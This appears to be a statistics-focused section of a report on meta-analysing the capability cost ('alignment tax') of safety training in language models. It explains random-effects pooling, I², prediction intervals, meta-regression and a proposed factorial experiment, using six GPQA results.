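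## How does a meta-analysis separate the average tax from its spread?

A meta-analysis of the alignment tax estimates both the average tax and how widely it varies across settings. The spread matters at least as much as the average for judging whether the tax has one size. Pooling the six GPQA results from the Safety Tax experiment gives an average tax of 11.6 points, but the spread is so wide that another setting of the same kind could show a small gain or a 30-point loss.

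### One true tax or many

The common-effect model assumes that every setting has the same true tax, μ, so measured taxes differ only through sampling error:

measured tax = μ + sampling error

The random-effects model gives each setting its own true tax, which comes from a bell-shaped (normal) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ:

measured tax = true tax in that setting + sampling error

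If every benchmark had a million questions, the measured taxes would be almost identical under the common-effect model, but under the random-effects model they would still differ from the average, typically by about τ. If τ is zero, the two models are the same.

*A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009) accepts the common-effect model for sound studies of a single physical constant, but says it rarely suits biomedical or social research, where studies differ in many ways. Studies of safety training do too, so the random-effects model is the more natural choice. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of Cochrane's handbook for reviews of medical evidence, says researchers should not choose between the models by testing whether the results differ significantly.

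The random-effects model assumes that the studies are exchangeable, which means that before seeing the results, the analyst has no reason to expect a larger effect in one study than in another. This assumption is demanding, and the six GPQA taxes don't quite meet it, because DirectRefusal's repetitive examples gave reason to expect larger losses than with SafeChain. Splitting the results by dataset would help, but would leave only three taxes in each group.

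### The weighted average and Cochran's Q

Both models give more weight to more precise results. In the common-effect model, the weight of a result is

w = 1 / (standard error)²

and the pooled average is

average = sum of (w × tax) / sum of w

The table applies this to the GPQA scores that Huang and colleagues published. The squared standard errors come from the unpaired formula, which gave a standard error of about 5 points for each tax.

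| Model and dataset | Tax | Squared standard error | Weight w | Contribution to Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B, DirectRefusal | 23.2 | 23.8 | 0.0420 | 5.64 |
| DeepSeek32B, DirectRefusal | 15.2 | 24.6 | 0.0406 | 0.50 |
| LIMO32B, DirectRefusal | 14.6 | 24.1 | 0.0415 | 0.37 |
| s1.1-32B, SafeChain | 7.1 | 24.9 | 0.0402 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek32B, SafeChain | 1.0 | 25.0 | 0.0400 | 4.53 |
| LIMO32B, SafeChain | 8.1 | 24.9 | 0.0402 | 0.51 |
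| Sum | | | 0.2445 | 12.39 |

The weights are almost equal because all six results come from the same 198 questions. The weighted sum of the taxes is 2.849, so the common-effect average is 2.849 / 0.2445 = 11.6 points. Its standard error is 1/√0.2445 = 2.0 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 7.7 to 15.6.

The last column adds up to Cochran's Q, which measures how far the results lie from their average, relative to their sampling errors:

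Q = sum of w × (tax − average)²

If all k settings had the same true tax, Q would average k − 1, its degrees of freedom. Here k − 1 is 5 and Q is 12.4. Sampling error alone would produce a Q at least this large about 3% of the time. The very high tax for s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal and the very low tax for DeepSeek32B with SafeChain account for most of Q.

Researchers often use Q to test whether the true effects differ at all, but with few studies it can easily miss real differences. Higgins and colleagues consider the test unimportant because they expect true effects to differ somewhat whenever an effect exists, and they want to know by how much.

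### From Q to τ and I²

The six measured taxes have a variance of 60.4 (a standard deviation of 7.8 points), of which sampling error should account for about 24.5. Subtracting that leaves 35.9 as an estimate of τ², so τ is about 6.0 points.

The usual formula makes the same subtraction through Q and allows for unequal weights:

τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (sum of w − sum of w² / sum of w)

For the six taxes, this is 7.39 / 0.2038 = 36.3, and τ is again 6.0 points. If Q is smaller than k − 1, analysts set τ to zero. This way of estimating τ is called the DerSimonian–Laird method. Deeks and colleagues report that other methods perform better in simulations, and Cochrane's software now uses one of them, restricted maximum likelihood, by default. The choice of method makes almost no difference here because the standard errors are so similar.

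I² expresses the excess in Q as a share of the total:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

About 60% of the variance in the measured taxes (7.39 / 12.39) comes from differences between the true taxes, and the other 40% is sampling error.

### The confidence interval and the prediction interval

The random-effects model adds τ² to each squared standard error before calculating the weights:

random-effects weight = 1 / ((standard error)² + τ²)

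A random-effects average weights the taxes more equally than a common-effect average, because even a perfectly measured tax describes only one setting. The weights barely change for the six GPQA taxes, and the average stays at 11.6. The choice of average would matter more for tests of different sizes. The tax for s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal had a standard error of 2.6 points on MATH500 and 10.9 on AIME24. A common-effect average would give the MATH500 result about 18 times as much weight, while a random-effects average with τ = 6 would give it less than four times as much.

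The standard error of the random-effects average is one divided by the square root of the summed weights, which is 3.2 points here. The 95% confidence interval is

average ± 1.96 × standard error of the average

or 5.3 to 17.8 points. It describes the uncertainty about μ, the average true tax.

This interval treats τ as known exactly. The Hartung–Knapp correction allows for the uncertainty in τ by rescaling the standard error to reflect the observed scatter of the results and by replacing 1.96 with a larger multiplier that depends on the number of studies (2.57 for six). The rescaling changes little here, so the interval widens to 3.4 to 19.7 almost entirely because of the larger multiplier.

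The prediction interval answers a different question: where would the true tax of a new, comparable setting probably fall? Higgins and colleagues proposed the formula

average ± t × √(τ² + (standard error of the average)²)

where t comes from a t-distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom and equals 2.78 for six studies. The square root is √(36.3 + 10.1) = 6.8 points, so the interval runs from −7 to 30 points. Deeks and colleagues use k − 1 degrees of freedom instead, which gives −6 to 29.

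| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average tax, common-effect model | 11.6 | 7.7 to 15.6 |
| Average tax, random-effects model | 11.6 | 5.3 to 17.8 |
| Average tax, with the Hartung–Knapp correction | 11.6 | 3.4 to 19.7 |
| True tax in a new setting | 11.6 | −7 to 30 |

The average tax is clearly positive by every method, but a new setting could still show a bonus of several points or a loss of 30. The chance of a bonus is about 8% under the prediction interval's assumptions. The confidence interval helps a developer judge whether this kind of safety training reduces capability on average, but a developer about to train a particular model needs the prediction interval to judge how bad the loss could be.

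More studies would narrow the confidence interval much more than the prediction interval. With 600 settings instead of six, and the same average and τ, the confidence interval would run from about 11 to 12 points, while the prediction interval would still run from about 0 to 23. The prediction interval would lose only the width that comes from uncertainty about μ and τ.

All these figures illustrate the method and are not an estimate for the field. They come from six results that one laboratory produced with models sharing one base model. The calculation also wrongly treats the six errors as independent, since each reasoning model's original score is used to calculate two of the taxes.

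### Why the average is not enough

Higgins and colleagues compared two sets of studies that had exactly the same average and standard error. The first was eight real trials of human albumin, a blood protein, as a treatment for critically ill patients. Their results agreed so well that the estimate of τ was zero. The second was 80 studies invented to match that average and standard error, with results that varied greatly in size and direction. Someone who saw only the average and its confidence interval could not tell the two sets apart, although the effect appears consistent in the first and heavily dependent on circumstances in the second.

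In their main example, 14 studies compared how easily people with eating disorders and healthy people could switch between tasks. The interval for the average difference ran from 0.19 to 0.53 standard deviations, clearly above zero. The prediction interval ran from −0.01 to 0.74, so the true difference in a new study of a similar group might be zero.

Research on language models has begun to use the same methods. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), which studies models that simulate human users, pooled a ratio measured in eight models. In one version of the test, the average was 0.068, with a confidence interval from 0.037 to 0.099, but the prediction interval ran from −0.021 to 0.157. The paper therefore warns against reading the average as a "universal constant", since a new family of models could plausibly have a value near zero.

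*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) also calculates both intervals, but calls a result "generalisable to new datasets" if it is significant in the random-effects model. If that means the confidence interval for the average excludes zero, the criterion is too weak, because the six GPQA taxes would meet it even though their prediction interval includes bonuses.

The random-effects model can also improve the estimate for each setting by moving the measured tax towards the average. It moves further when the measurement is less precise or τ is smaller. For s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal, the estimate falls from 23.2 points to 18.6, and for DeepSeek32B with SafeChain it rises from 1.0 to 5.3. The adjustment allows for the likelihood that the most extreme results are partly luck. But it assumes the settings are exchangeable, and pulling a SafeChain result towards an average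 that includes DirectRefusal may well overcorrect it.

### What ends up in τ

A meta-analysis counts any variation that the standard errors leave out, such as differences between training runs, as heterogeneity. If random seeds added 4.4 points of noise, as in the Greek experiment by Kirouane and Petrocheilos, the estimate of τ would fall from 6.0 points to about 4.1. Q would be about 6.9, a value that could easily arise by chance.

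Standard errors that are too large have the opposite effect. A paired standard error of about 3.6 points, which Wang's results suggest, would raise the estimate of τ to 6.9 points and I² to 79%. The six taxes could therefore be weak or strong evidence of heterogeneity, depending on information that Huang and colleagues did not publish.

Bias can enter τ as well. Higgins and colleagues divide the effect that a study measures into the true effect and a bias:

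effect measured = true effect + bias

Bias increases τ if it differs between studies, as it would if rival teams each favoured their own method. Bias that all studies share shifts the average instead. Higgins and colleagues suggest including features linked to bias in the analysis, but acknowledge that bias is often hard to separate from real differences.

The unit of measurement also affects τ. A tax in percentage points is a difference between two proportions, and Deeks and colleagues generally advise against pooling such differences because they tend to vary more between studies than ratios do. A model can lose 30 points if it starts at 90%, but not if it starts at 20%. The odds ratio is an alternative that compares the odds of a correct answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) before and after training. For the six GPQA results, a common-effect analysis of the log odds ratios gives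 a Q of 12.1 and an I² of 59%, almost the same as before. The choice of unit hardly matters for these results because the models all started between 49% and 59%. It would matter much more in a pool that combined MATH500, where s1.1-32B started at 92%, with SimpleQA, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 3%.

### I² is not a size

People often read a high I² as a sign that the true effects differ greatly. Higgins and López-López (2025), in *Reflections on the I-squared index for measuring inconsistency in meta-analysis*, call this a widespread mistake. Higgins helped to introduce the index in 2002. It measures how inconsistent the results are, given their sampling errors, and another way of writing it makes this clear:

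I² = τ² / (τ² + typical squared standard error)

For the six taxes, I² is 36.3 / (36.3 + 24.5) = 60%. This percentage depends on the number of questions as well as on how much the true taxes vary. If GPQA had ten times as many questions and τ stayed at 6 points, the typical squared standard error would fall to 2.45 and I² would rise to 94%. With only 20 questions and the same τ, I² would be 13%.

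The number of questions affects the prediction interval much less. With ten times as many questions and the same average and τ, the interval would still run from about −7 to 30 points, because most of its width comes from τ and the small number of settings.

*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* contains an example of τ and I² moving in opposite directions. In one version of its test, τ was 0.033 and I² was 63%. In another, τ was lower, at 0.028, but I² was higher, at 85%. A reader who compared only the I² values would conclude that the models differed more in the second version, although the estimates of τ suggest they differed less.

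The usual labels for I² make the confusion worse. The paper that popularised the index tentatively called 25%, 50% and 75% low, moderate and high. Higgins and López-López say that the labels were meant only for randomised medical trials and that researchers have applied them far more widely. In 134 meta-analyses of the prevalence of diseases and other conditions, the median I² was 97%, because such studies can be so large that even trivial differences exceed sampling error. Benchmark scores are also proportions, and a meta-analysis of tests with thousands of questions could produce an I² above 90% even if the taxes differed by only a few points.

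I² also depends on how analysts calculate it. For 13 trials of a tuberculosis vaccine, Higgins and López-López got values from 47% to 94% by combining different estimates of τ with different definitions of a typical standard error. They recommend using τ to describe how much effects vary, preferably with a prediction interval.

### Six results are very few

The estimate of 6 points for τ is very uncertain. The Q-profile method, a standard way to find the values of τ compatible with the observed scatter, gives a 95% interval from zero to about 18 points for the six taxes. If τ were zero, every setting would have the same tax, whereas at 18 points large bonuses would be common.

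This uncertainty affects both kinds of interval. Partlett and Riley (2016), in *Random effects meta-analysis*, tested them by simulating thousands of meta-analyses with known true values. A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time. The table shows how often the intervals did so when the studies were equally precise and τ² equalled the squared standard error. For the six GPQA taxes, τ² is about 1.5 times the squared standard error, so the simulated conditions are a fairly close match.

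| Number of studies | Ordinary confidence interval | Hartung–Knapp confidence interval | Prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89.6% | 94.6% | 100% |
| 5 | 91.0% | 94.8% | 92.8% |
| 7 | 92.2% | 94.9% | 89.0% |
| 10 | 92.9% | 94.7% | 88.3% |
| 100 | 94.7% | 94.8% | 94.9% |

The ordinary confidence interval is too narrow when there are few studies. The Hartung–Knapp correction fixes this well, but it works less well when study sizes differ greatly. With seven studies of mixed sizes, the corrected interval contained the true average 92.0% of the time. The researchers found no comparable remedy for the prediction interval among the methods they tried, and they advise caution in using it.

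A method's prediction intervals can have the right coverage on average because some are too wide and others far too narrow, so a single interval can be misleading. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, measured the share of true effects that each simulated interval covered. With only five studies, one advanced method's intervals covered 95% on average, even when heterogeneity was high. But about 60% of the intervals covered more than 99%, and a few covered only 20% to 60%.

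In a simulation closer to the GPQA example, with seven studies and an I² of 71%, the formula used above gave intervals that covered 80% to 90% of the true effects on average, depending on the version. Nobody can tell from six results alone whether the interval from −7 to 30 is one of the wide or narrow ones.

*Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation* (Noma and Schwarzer, 2026) proposes a method that draws many values of τ compatible with the data instead of relying on a single estimate. For each value, it draws an average that fits that value, and then a new true effect. The middle 95% of these simulated effects form the interval. In their tests, the intervals succeeded at least as often as those from earlier methods and were usually only slightly wider. The method still assumes that true effects follow a normal distribution,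 and six results are too few to confirm this.

Statisticians disagree about how many studies a prediction interval needs. Deeks and colleagues encourage using one with about five or more studies, provided a funnel plot is not clearly lopsided. Mátrai and colleagues recommend at least 15 studies when I² is above 50%, and 30 when it is lower. The GPQA example has enough studies for the first recommendation but not the second. With so few studies, Mátrai and colleagues would leave out the prediction interval, and they note that it may be better to report the individual results without any summary.

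## Can the data show which features of a setting drive the cost?

The published data can't yet show which features drive the alignment tax. In the six GPQA results from the Safety Tax experiment, the choice of training data and the amount of safety gained each seem to explain all the variation, and six results aren't enough to separate their effects. The wider literature has the same problem because models, methods, tests and laboratories tend to change together from one paper to the next.

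### Meta-regression on six results

Meta-regression extends the random-effects model by letting the expected tax depend on features of the setting, which statisticians call moderators. With one moderator, x, the model is

measured tax = a + b × x + remaining heterogeneity + sampling error

Let x be 1 for DirectRefusal and 0 for SafeChain. Then a is the average tax with SafeChain, and b is the extra tax with DirectRefusal. Weighted by precision as before, the published GPQA scores give these estimates, in points:

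| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Average tax with SafeChain (a) | 5.4 | 2.9 |
| Average tax with DirectRefusal (a + b) | 17.7 | 2.8 |
| Difference (b) | 12.3 | 4.0 |

The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 4 to 20 points, or from 1 to 24 with the larger multiplier that suits so few results. Cochran's Q falls from 12.4 to 3.1. That is less than its 4 degrees of freedom, so the estimate of τ within each dataset is zero. Analysts often report the share of heterogeneity that a moderator explains:

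share explained = 1 − (τ² with the moderator / τ² without it)

Here it is 1 − 0/36.3, or 100%.

That figure is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the Q-profile interval for the remaining τ runs from zero to about 11.5 points. The tax could still vary widely between models trained on the same dataset. If the true τ within each dataset were 5 points, an experiment of this size would produce an estimate of zero about a quarter of the time.

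### Training data or safety gain?

DirectRefusal also made the models much safer, lowering the harmful score by 44 points on average, compared with 12 for SafeChain. The next table shows the regression results with the safety gain in place of the training data, and then with both. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Moderators | Extra tax with DirectRefusal | Extra tax per point of safety gain | Estimated τ |
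|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 12.3 (4.0) | | 0 |
| Safety gain | | 0.29 (0.10) | 0 |
| Both | 7.7 (6.4) | 0.15 (0.16) | 0 |

Either moderator seems to explain all the variation in the alignment tax when it is the only one in the regression. With both included, neither effect is distinguishable from zero, because the two moderators are confounded and overlap too much to separate their effects.

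The closest match is between LIMO32B trained with DirectRefusal and s1.1-32B trained with SafeChain. Their harmful scores fell by 28.3 and 29.6 points, and their taxes were 14.6 and 7.1 points. This suggests that DirectRefusal has a higher tax for the same safety gain, but the difference in tax has a standard error of 7 points and the models are different.

Even if the safety gain could be ruled out as the cause, the training datasets would still differ in the length, variety and source of their reasoning, and any of these could matter. DirectRefusal's short reasoning isn't an obvious cause, since Xie and colleagues cite work in which shorter safety reasoning gave a better trade-off.

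Meta-regression results are observational even when the studies themselves are randomised trials, according to Cochrane training slides (2022). Huang and colleagues compared the datasets fairly by training each model on both, but they did not vary the safety gain separately, so the reason for the difference remains unclear.

### Moderators that explain too much

A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten studies per moderator, but the GPQA example has six results from one study. Deeks and colleagues say that most Cochrane reviews have too few studies to investigate the causes of heterogeneity reliably. Trying many moderators makes this worse. *Variable selection in linear mixed model meta-regression with suspected interaction effects* (2026) points out that an exploratory search is more likely to find real causes but also more likely to find false ones.

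In *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026), Ma, Li and colleagues show how large a false finding can be. They studied 126 combinations of a language model and a framework, the software that gives the model its tools and workflow for programming tasks. They measured how strongly features of an agent's behaviour, such as the number of steps it took, were associated with success. The strength of the association between number of steps and success varied across combinations. The framework explained 64% of that variation, and the model family explained 10%.

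They then shuffled the framework labels at random. The shuffled labels still explained 33% of the variation on average across 13 features, and more than 45% in one shuffle out of twenty, because there were 43 frameworks and at most 119 usable combinations, so many frameworks had only a few results to fit. The 64% is well above what chance produces, but 40% would have been within the range of chance.

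Ma and colleagues also had too few combinations to put framework and model family in the same regression, so neither percentage is adjusted for the other factor. A literature on the alignment tax would have the same weakness if it covered dozens of methods, most of them tested in one or two papers.

The shuffling test can't strongly support any moderator in the GPQA example. There are only 20 ways to label three of the six results "DirectRefusal". The real labels produce the largest gap, but swapping the two labels produces an equally large gap in the other direction. The two-sided p-value is therefore 2/20, or 10%, which is the lowest possible for six results split this way.

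### A hundred taxes, a few comparisons

Many estimates of the alignment tax can provide little independent evidence if they share baselines. Lee and colleagues compared six methods on seven models, so their 42 average taxes rely on only seven baselines. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had a suspiciously low GPQA score before safety training, and that one score contributed to alignment bonuses for all six methods.

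Results can also depend on each other because they share test questions, a pretrained starting model or a laboratory. A laboratory's scoring software or limit on answer length may shift every tax it reports.

In the GPQA example, each reasoning model's baseline is used in two taxes, which gives their errors a correlation of about 0.5. Allowing for this has opposite effects on two results:

| Quantity | Standard error if the errors were independent | Standard error allowing for shared baselines |
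|---|---|---|
| Average of the six taxes (common-effect model) | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| DirectRefusal minus SafeChain | 4.0 | 2.8 |

The six taxes share three independent baselines, so their average is less certain than it would be with six. When the same model trains on both datasets, its baseline cancels out of the difference between its two taxes, which makes that difference more certain. Comparing results within a laboratory is therefore often more reliable than the separate taxes suggest, and averaging them is often less reliable.

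The design effect gives a rough idea of how much information is lost from an average:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × correlation

Here m is the number of results in each cluster. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in notes that AI agents keep for themselves, ran five models on each of nine random seeds. The seed also set the topic, and results with the same seed had a correlation of 0.69. The design effect was about 3.75, so 45 runs carried as much information as 12 independent ones. Adding more models would hardly have helped, and the paper concludes that the money should have been spent on more seeds.

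If ten laboratories each report ten taxes, and taxes from the same laboratory have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5. The hundred taxes then give roughly as much information about the average tax as 18 independent ones.

### Multilevel models and robust standard errors

*Comparing Three Approaches to Handling Dependency* (Sun, Wang and Lambert, 2025) uses research on writing skills to compare ways of dealing with dependent results. The simplest is to average the results within each study. This removes the dependence, but in research on the alignment tax it would also remove the comparisons between methods that make a study useful.

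A multilevel model keeps every result and separates the variation between studies from the variation within them:

measured tax = overall average + study's deviation + result's deviation within the study + sampling error

Rohde, Klingwort and Borgs (2025) used such a model in *A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models*. They analysed 195 accuracy scores from 20 studies of how accurately machine learning could label the opinions in tweets, with 2 to 39 scores per study. The average accuracy was 80% (confidence interval 75% to 85%). About 71% of the variation was between studies and 29% within them, while sampling error was negligible.

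Having only 20 studies limited their search for moderators. A model with the type of algorithm, the language and the number of opinion categories explained 34% of the variation between studies. A model with all twelve recorded features, which needed 28 coefficients, explained 33%. Some of the larger model's estimates were too imprecise to be useful. For example, one coefficient for the topic of the tweets had an interval from −16 to 16, on a scale that runs only from 0 to about 1.6.

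The type of algorithm was the most consistent moderator. Deep learning outperformed classical methods in every version of the model, and the estimate of its advantage had a narrow interval. Studies often test several algorithms on the same tweets but usually cover only one language or topic. Evidence on the alignment tax is probably also much better for training methods, which many papers compare directly, than for laboratories.

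Robust variance estimation changes the standard errors of the estimates but not the estimates themselves. An ordinary regression treats ten results from one laboratory as independent, even if all ten lie above its prediction. The robust method adds up the prediction errors within each laboratory, so ten errors in the same direction count as one large error. It then calculates the standard error from the variation between laboratories. The analyst doesn't need to know how strongly results from the same laboratory are correlated, but does need a reasonable number of laboratories. With only one, as in the GPQA example, the method can't produce a standard error.

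Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used both methods together in *AutoAnalysis*, a meta-analysis of 1,955 results from 420 papers on how well people perform when they work with AI. Performance differed with several features, including whether the person and the AI divided up the work. Because these features overlap across studies, *AutoAnalysis* treats the findings as exploratory and calls for controlled experiments. A few hundred measurements of the alignment tax probably couldn't separate the effects of overlapping features either.

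### One model for the tax

A multilevel model for the whole literature could include the main suspects at once:

measured tax = μ + model + method + task + laboratory + β × (safety gain − 30) + setting + sampling error

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| μ | Average tax for a safety gain of 30 points |
| Model | How far a model's tax tends to lie above or below the average |
| Method | The same for a training method, including its data |
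| Task | The same for a capability test |
| Laboratory | The same for a team's test software, answer limits and other habits |
| β | Extra tax for each extra point of safety gain |
| Setting | Whatever is peculiar to one combination of the features above |
| Sampling error | Chance in the choice of test questions |

Subtracting 30 from the safety gain only makes μ easier to interpret. Any typical gain would work, as long as every study measured safety gain on the same test.

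The analysis estimates a separate standard deviation for each of the model, method, task and laboratory terms. If the standard deviation were 10 points for methods and 2 for laboratories, the choice of method would matter far more than the choice of laboratory. The standard deviation of the setting term measures the remaining heterogeneity and corresponds to τ in the meta-regression.

These terms are crossed, because one laboratory tests several models and several laboratories test the same model. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI systems that mark short answers, analyzes data with a similar structure, grouped by question, study, model and training approach. It warns that treating every row of such a dataset as independent makes the results look more precise than they are.

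The analysis estimates each term by partial pooling, which adjusts it towards the average, as the random-effects model does for single settings. Results for one method therefore affect the estimates for others. Suppose the standard deviation between methods is 6 points and a new method's measured tax is 10 points above average. With a standard error of 6 points, the model reduces the excess to 5 points. With a standard error of 2 points, it reduces the excess only to 9. A method tested once on 30 problems is therefore unlikely to rank as the best or worst in the literature.

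The equation is still too simple in at least two ways. It gives each method the same effect on the tax in every model, but in Lee and colleagues' results, SafeChain gave the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model a bonus and a similar-sized Llama-based model a tax. A separate term for each pairing of method and model family would allow for such differences, but would need results for many pairings. The equation also adds the same amount to the tax for each point of safety gain, although the last few points may well add more.

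No statistical model can separate the effects of features that never vary independently. If only one laboratory has tested a method, its results can't show whether the method or the laboratory lowered the tax. Partial pooling would attribute part of the reduction to each, based mostly on how much the tax varies across other methods and laboratories.

### HiBayES

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes software that the UK AI Security Institute has published for fitting models of this kind to test results. The software uses Bayesian statistics, so the analyst starts with a prior, a statement of which values are plausible, and updates it with the test results.

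One of their examples estimates how well Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, did at programming and reasoning:

| Area | Questions | Estimated accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 1,257 | 47% | 44% to 49% |
| Reasoning | 6,768 | 84% | 83% to 85% |

Counting every question equally would give an overall accuracy of about 78%, because there were more reasoning questions. HiBayES put the overall estimate midway between the two areas, with an interval wide enough to span both, because two areas provide little evidence about how the model would do in a third.

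HiBayES works with individual right and wrong answers. This would also solve the problem of shared baselines, because the software could calculate every tax from one copy of the answers each model gave before safety training.

Two of the choices in these examples would be risky in a study of the alignment tax. One is the prior in the example above, which makes it unlikely that the standard deviation between areas exceeds about 0.2 in log odds, or about 5 percentage points for scores near 50%. The actual gap was 37 points, and data from thousands of questions easily overrode the prior. But with results from only four or five laboratories, a prior this strict could make real differences between them look small.

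Luettgau and colleagues also treat two models as equivalent if one's interval lies inside the other's. A model tested on very few questions has a wide interval that may contain those of many other models, so this rule could lead them to mistake a lack of data for a lack of difference. An equivalence test with a stated limit on the size of the difference is safer.

### Has anyone pooled the alignment tax?

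Nobody appears to have published a meta-analysis of the alignment tax as of December 2026. Surveys describe the studies in words. For example, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) summarises three papers on the tax, including those by Lin and colleagues and Huang and colleagues, but doesn't calculate an average. It also defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training "inevitably" causes, which rules out an alignment bonus.

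*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) comes closest to a pooled estimate. The study fine-tuned several models on people's ratings of AI answers and pooled the effects across models with the DerSimonian–Laird method. It also tested seven models on 1,000 MMLU questions after 17 training runs, and the changes it reports include a loss of 2.6 points and a gain of 1.2. The unpaired standard error of such a change is about 2 points, so both could be chance. According to the paper, the MMLU scores only show the models' general ability and don't evaluate the fine-tuning.

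The labour needed to fill this gap is becoming less of an obstacle. In the *AutoAnalysis* project, AI agents search for papers, decide which ones qualify and extract the numbers, repeating the process as new papers appear. When a second AI system checked the figures taken from 30 papers, it found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. Vaccaro and colleagues consider their checks too small to establish how accurate the system is. A similar project on the alignment tax would also need papers to report their baselines, safety gains and numbers of questions.

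### An experiment that could separate the features

To find out what drives the tax, a team would have to vary the features itself. It could choose two options for each of four features and train every combination:

| Feature | Options |
|---|---|
| Model family | Qwen or Llama |
| Model size | About 8 billion or about 70 billion parameters |
| Safety data | Short, fixed reasoning or long, varied reasoning |
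| Weights trained | All of them or LoRA |

This makes 16 combinations. Because each option appears equally often with every other, size can't be confounded with family, or data with LoRA.

The team would also have to match the safety gains. It could save each model at short intervals during training and use the first version whose harmful score fell to 20%, then the first to reach 5%. The team could then measure the tax at two levels of safety from one run. It should choose the versions with one set of harmful requests and check them with another, since a version that reaches 5% partly by luck will look worse on new requests. If a method never reaches 5%, the team should report that. For ordinary fine-tuning, Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend the reverse, where researchers fix the capability goal before comparing safety.

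The number of runs depends on how much the tax varies when only the random seed changes. Let s be the standard deviation between such runs, and N the total number of runs. For a feature with two options,

standard error of its average effect = 2s / √N

standard error of the change in its effect between two groups of models = 4s / √N

The second formula applies to questions such as whether LoRA lowers the tax by more in Llama than in Qwen. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026) uses 2.9 standard errors as the smallest effect that an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting. By that standard, detecting a 3-point effect requires the following numbers of runs, rounded up to whole sets of 16, with at least two seeds per combination:

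| Standard deviation between seeds | Runs for a 3-point average effect | Runs for a 3-point change in an effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 32 | 32 |
| 2 points | 32 | 64 |
| 4.4 points (as in the Greek experiment) | 80 | 304 |

A sensible plan would be to train 32 models first, estimate the noise and then decide how many more to train. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, used a first stage of this size, with two seeds for each of 16 combinations, to test five changes to the design of small language models. A standard method that estimates noise from a single seed had given a figure about six times too high, which hid real effects that the repeated runs revealed.

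His results also show why it is useful to test features together. A gate on the model's attention layers improved the model when he added it alone but had almost no benefit on average across the 16 combinations. A training method that lowers the tax in one setting could likewise do nothing in others.

Sengupta saved runs by testing only half of the 32 possible combinations. In the same way, a team could add a fifth feature to the tax experiment, such as mixing in general data, without training more models. But the team could then no longer tell some effects apart. For example, the average effect of one feature would be mixed with any effect that appears only when the other four features combine in a particular way.

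If s is about 2 points, 64 runs would be enough, with four seeds per combination. At the speeds Huang and colleagues report for 32-billion-parameter models, 64 runs of the length they used would take about 13 hours on eight graphics processors. Training until the harmful score reaches 5% could take longer. Testing would probably take more computing time than training, because giving 64 models 5,000 questions each means generating 320,000 long answers, plus the answers needed to match the safety gains.

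The experiment needs thousands of questions because extra seeds don't reduce the error from the choice of questions. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares two designs for agents that solve mazes, separates these sources of noise by training both designs on the same 30 seeds. With questions in place of mazes, the squared error of a model's average score is

seed variance / S + question variance / Q + seed-by-question variance / (S × Q) + answer variance / (S × Q × R)

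S is the number of seeds, Q the number of questions and R the number of answers to each question. Only a larger Q reduces the second term. If the team publishes every model's result on every question, other researchers can estimate all four terms and compare the models question by question.

A stricter version would also include models trained on the same amount of ordinary data, to separate the effect of safety examples from that of any further training. This adds 32 runs (four models, two ways of training the weights and four seeds), for a total of 96. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) used a similar control for safety instructions in medical prompts, comparing them with neutral prompts and with prompts that matched only their format. It also formally tested whether the effect differed between models.

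Two model families are enough to compare Qwen with Llama, but they give a very imprecise estimate of how much the tax varies between families in general. With two families, the 95% interval for the between-family standard deviation runs from about half the estimate to more than 30 times the estimate. With eight, it runs from about two thirds of the estimate to twice the estimate. A team that cared more about predicting the tax in a new family than about the effect of size could use the same 64 runs to train eight families at one size, with two seeds per combination.

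## What may a pooled figure claim?

A pooled alignment tax is an average over a particular mix of settings, so it changes when the mix changes, even if every training method stays the same. In a debate about psychology research, some critics concluded that averages over unlike studies mean nothing. Defenders thought such averages were useful if the analyst said which population they described and how widely the effects varied. Both arguments apply equally well to the six GPQA results from the Safety Tax experiment.

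### The case against averages

A nudge is a small change to how someone presents a choice, such as making one option the default. A 2022 meta-analysis pooled 447 effects of nudges and reported an average of 0.43 standard deviations. *Meaningless Means* (Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson, 2022) criticizes this figure, comparing it to the average effect of walking, which can bring people closer to the kitchen, burn calories or take them over a cliff.

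They object that invalid studies don't cancel out the way random errors tend to in a large pool. A study with a confounded design does not offset one with faulty statistics, and if one kind of result is easier to publish, the errors will probably push the average toward that result. The statistician Andrew Gelman agrees in *Joe Simmons, Leif Nelson, and Uri Simonsohn agree with us* (2023), a post on his blog, Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science. The nudge meta-analysis included 11 papers by a discredited food researcher and one other paper that had been retracted, but Gelman says he would distrust it even without those 12, because so many of the remaining papers reported only significant results.

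They also object that an average over interventions of different strengths depends on which ones researchers happened to test. If blatant reminders work and subtle ones don't, the average effect of reminders will be larger when more of the studies used blatant ones.

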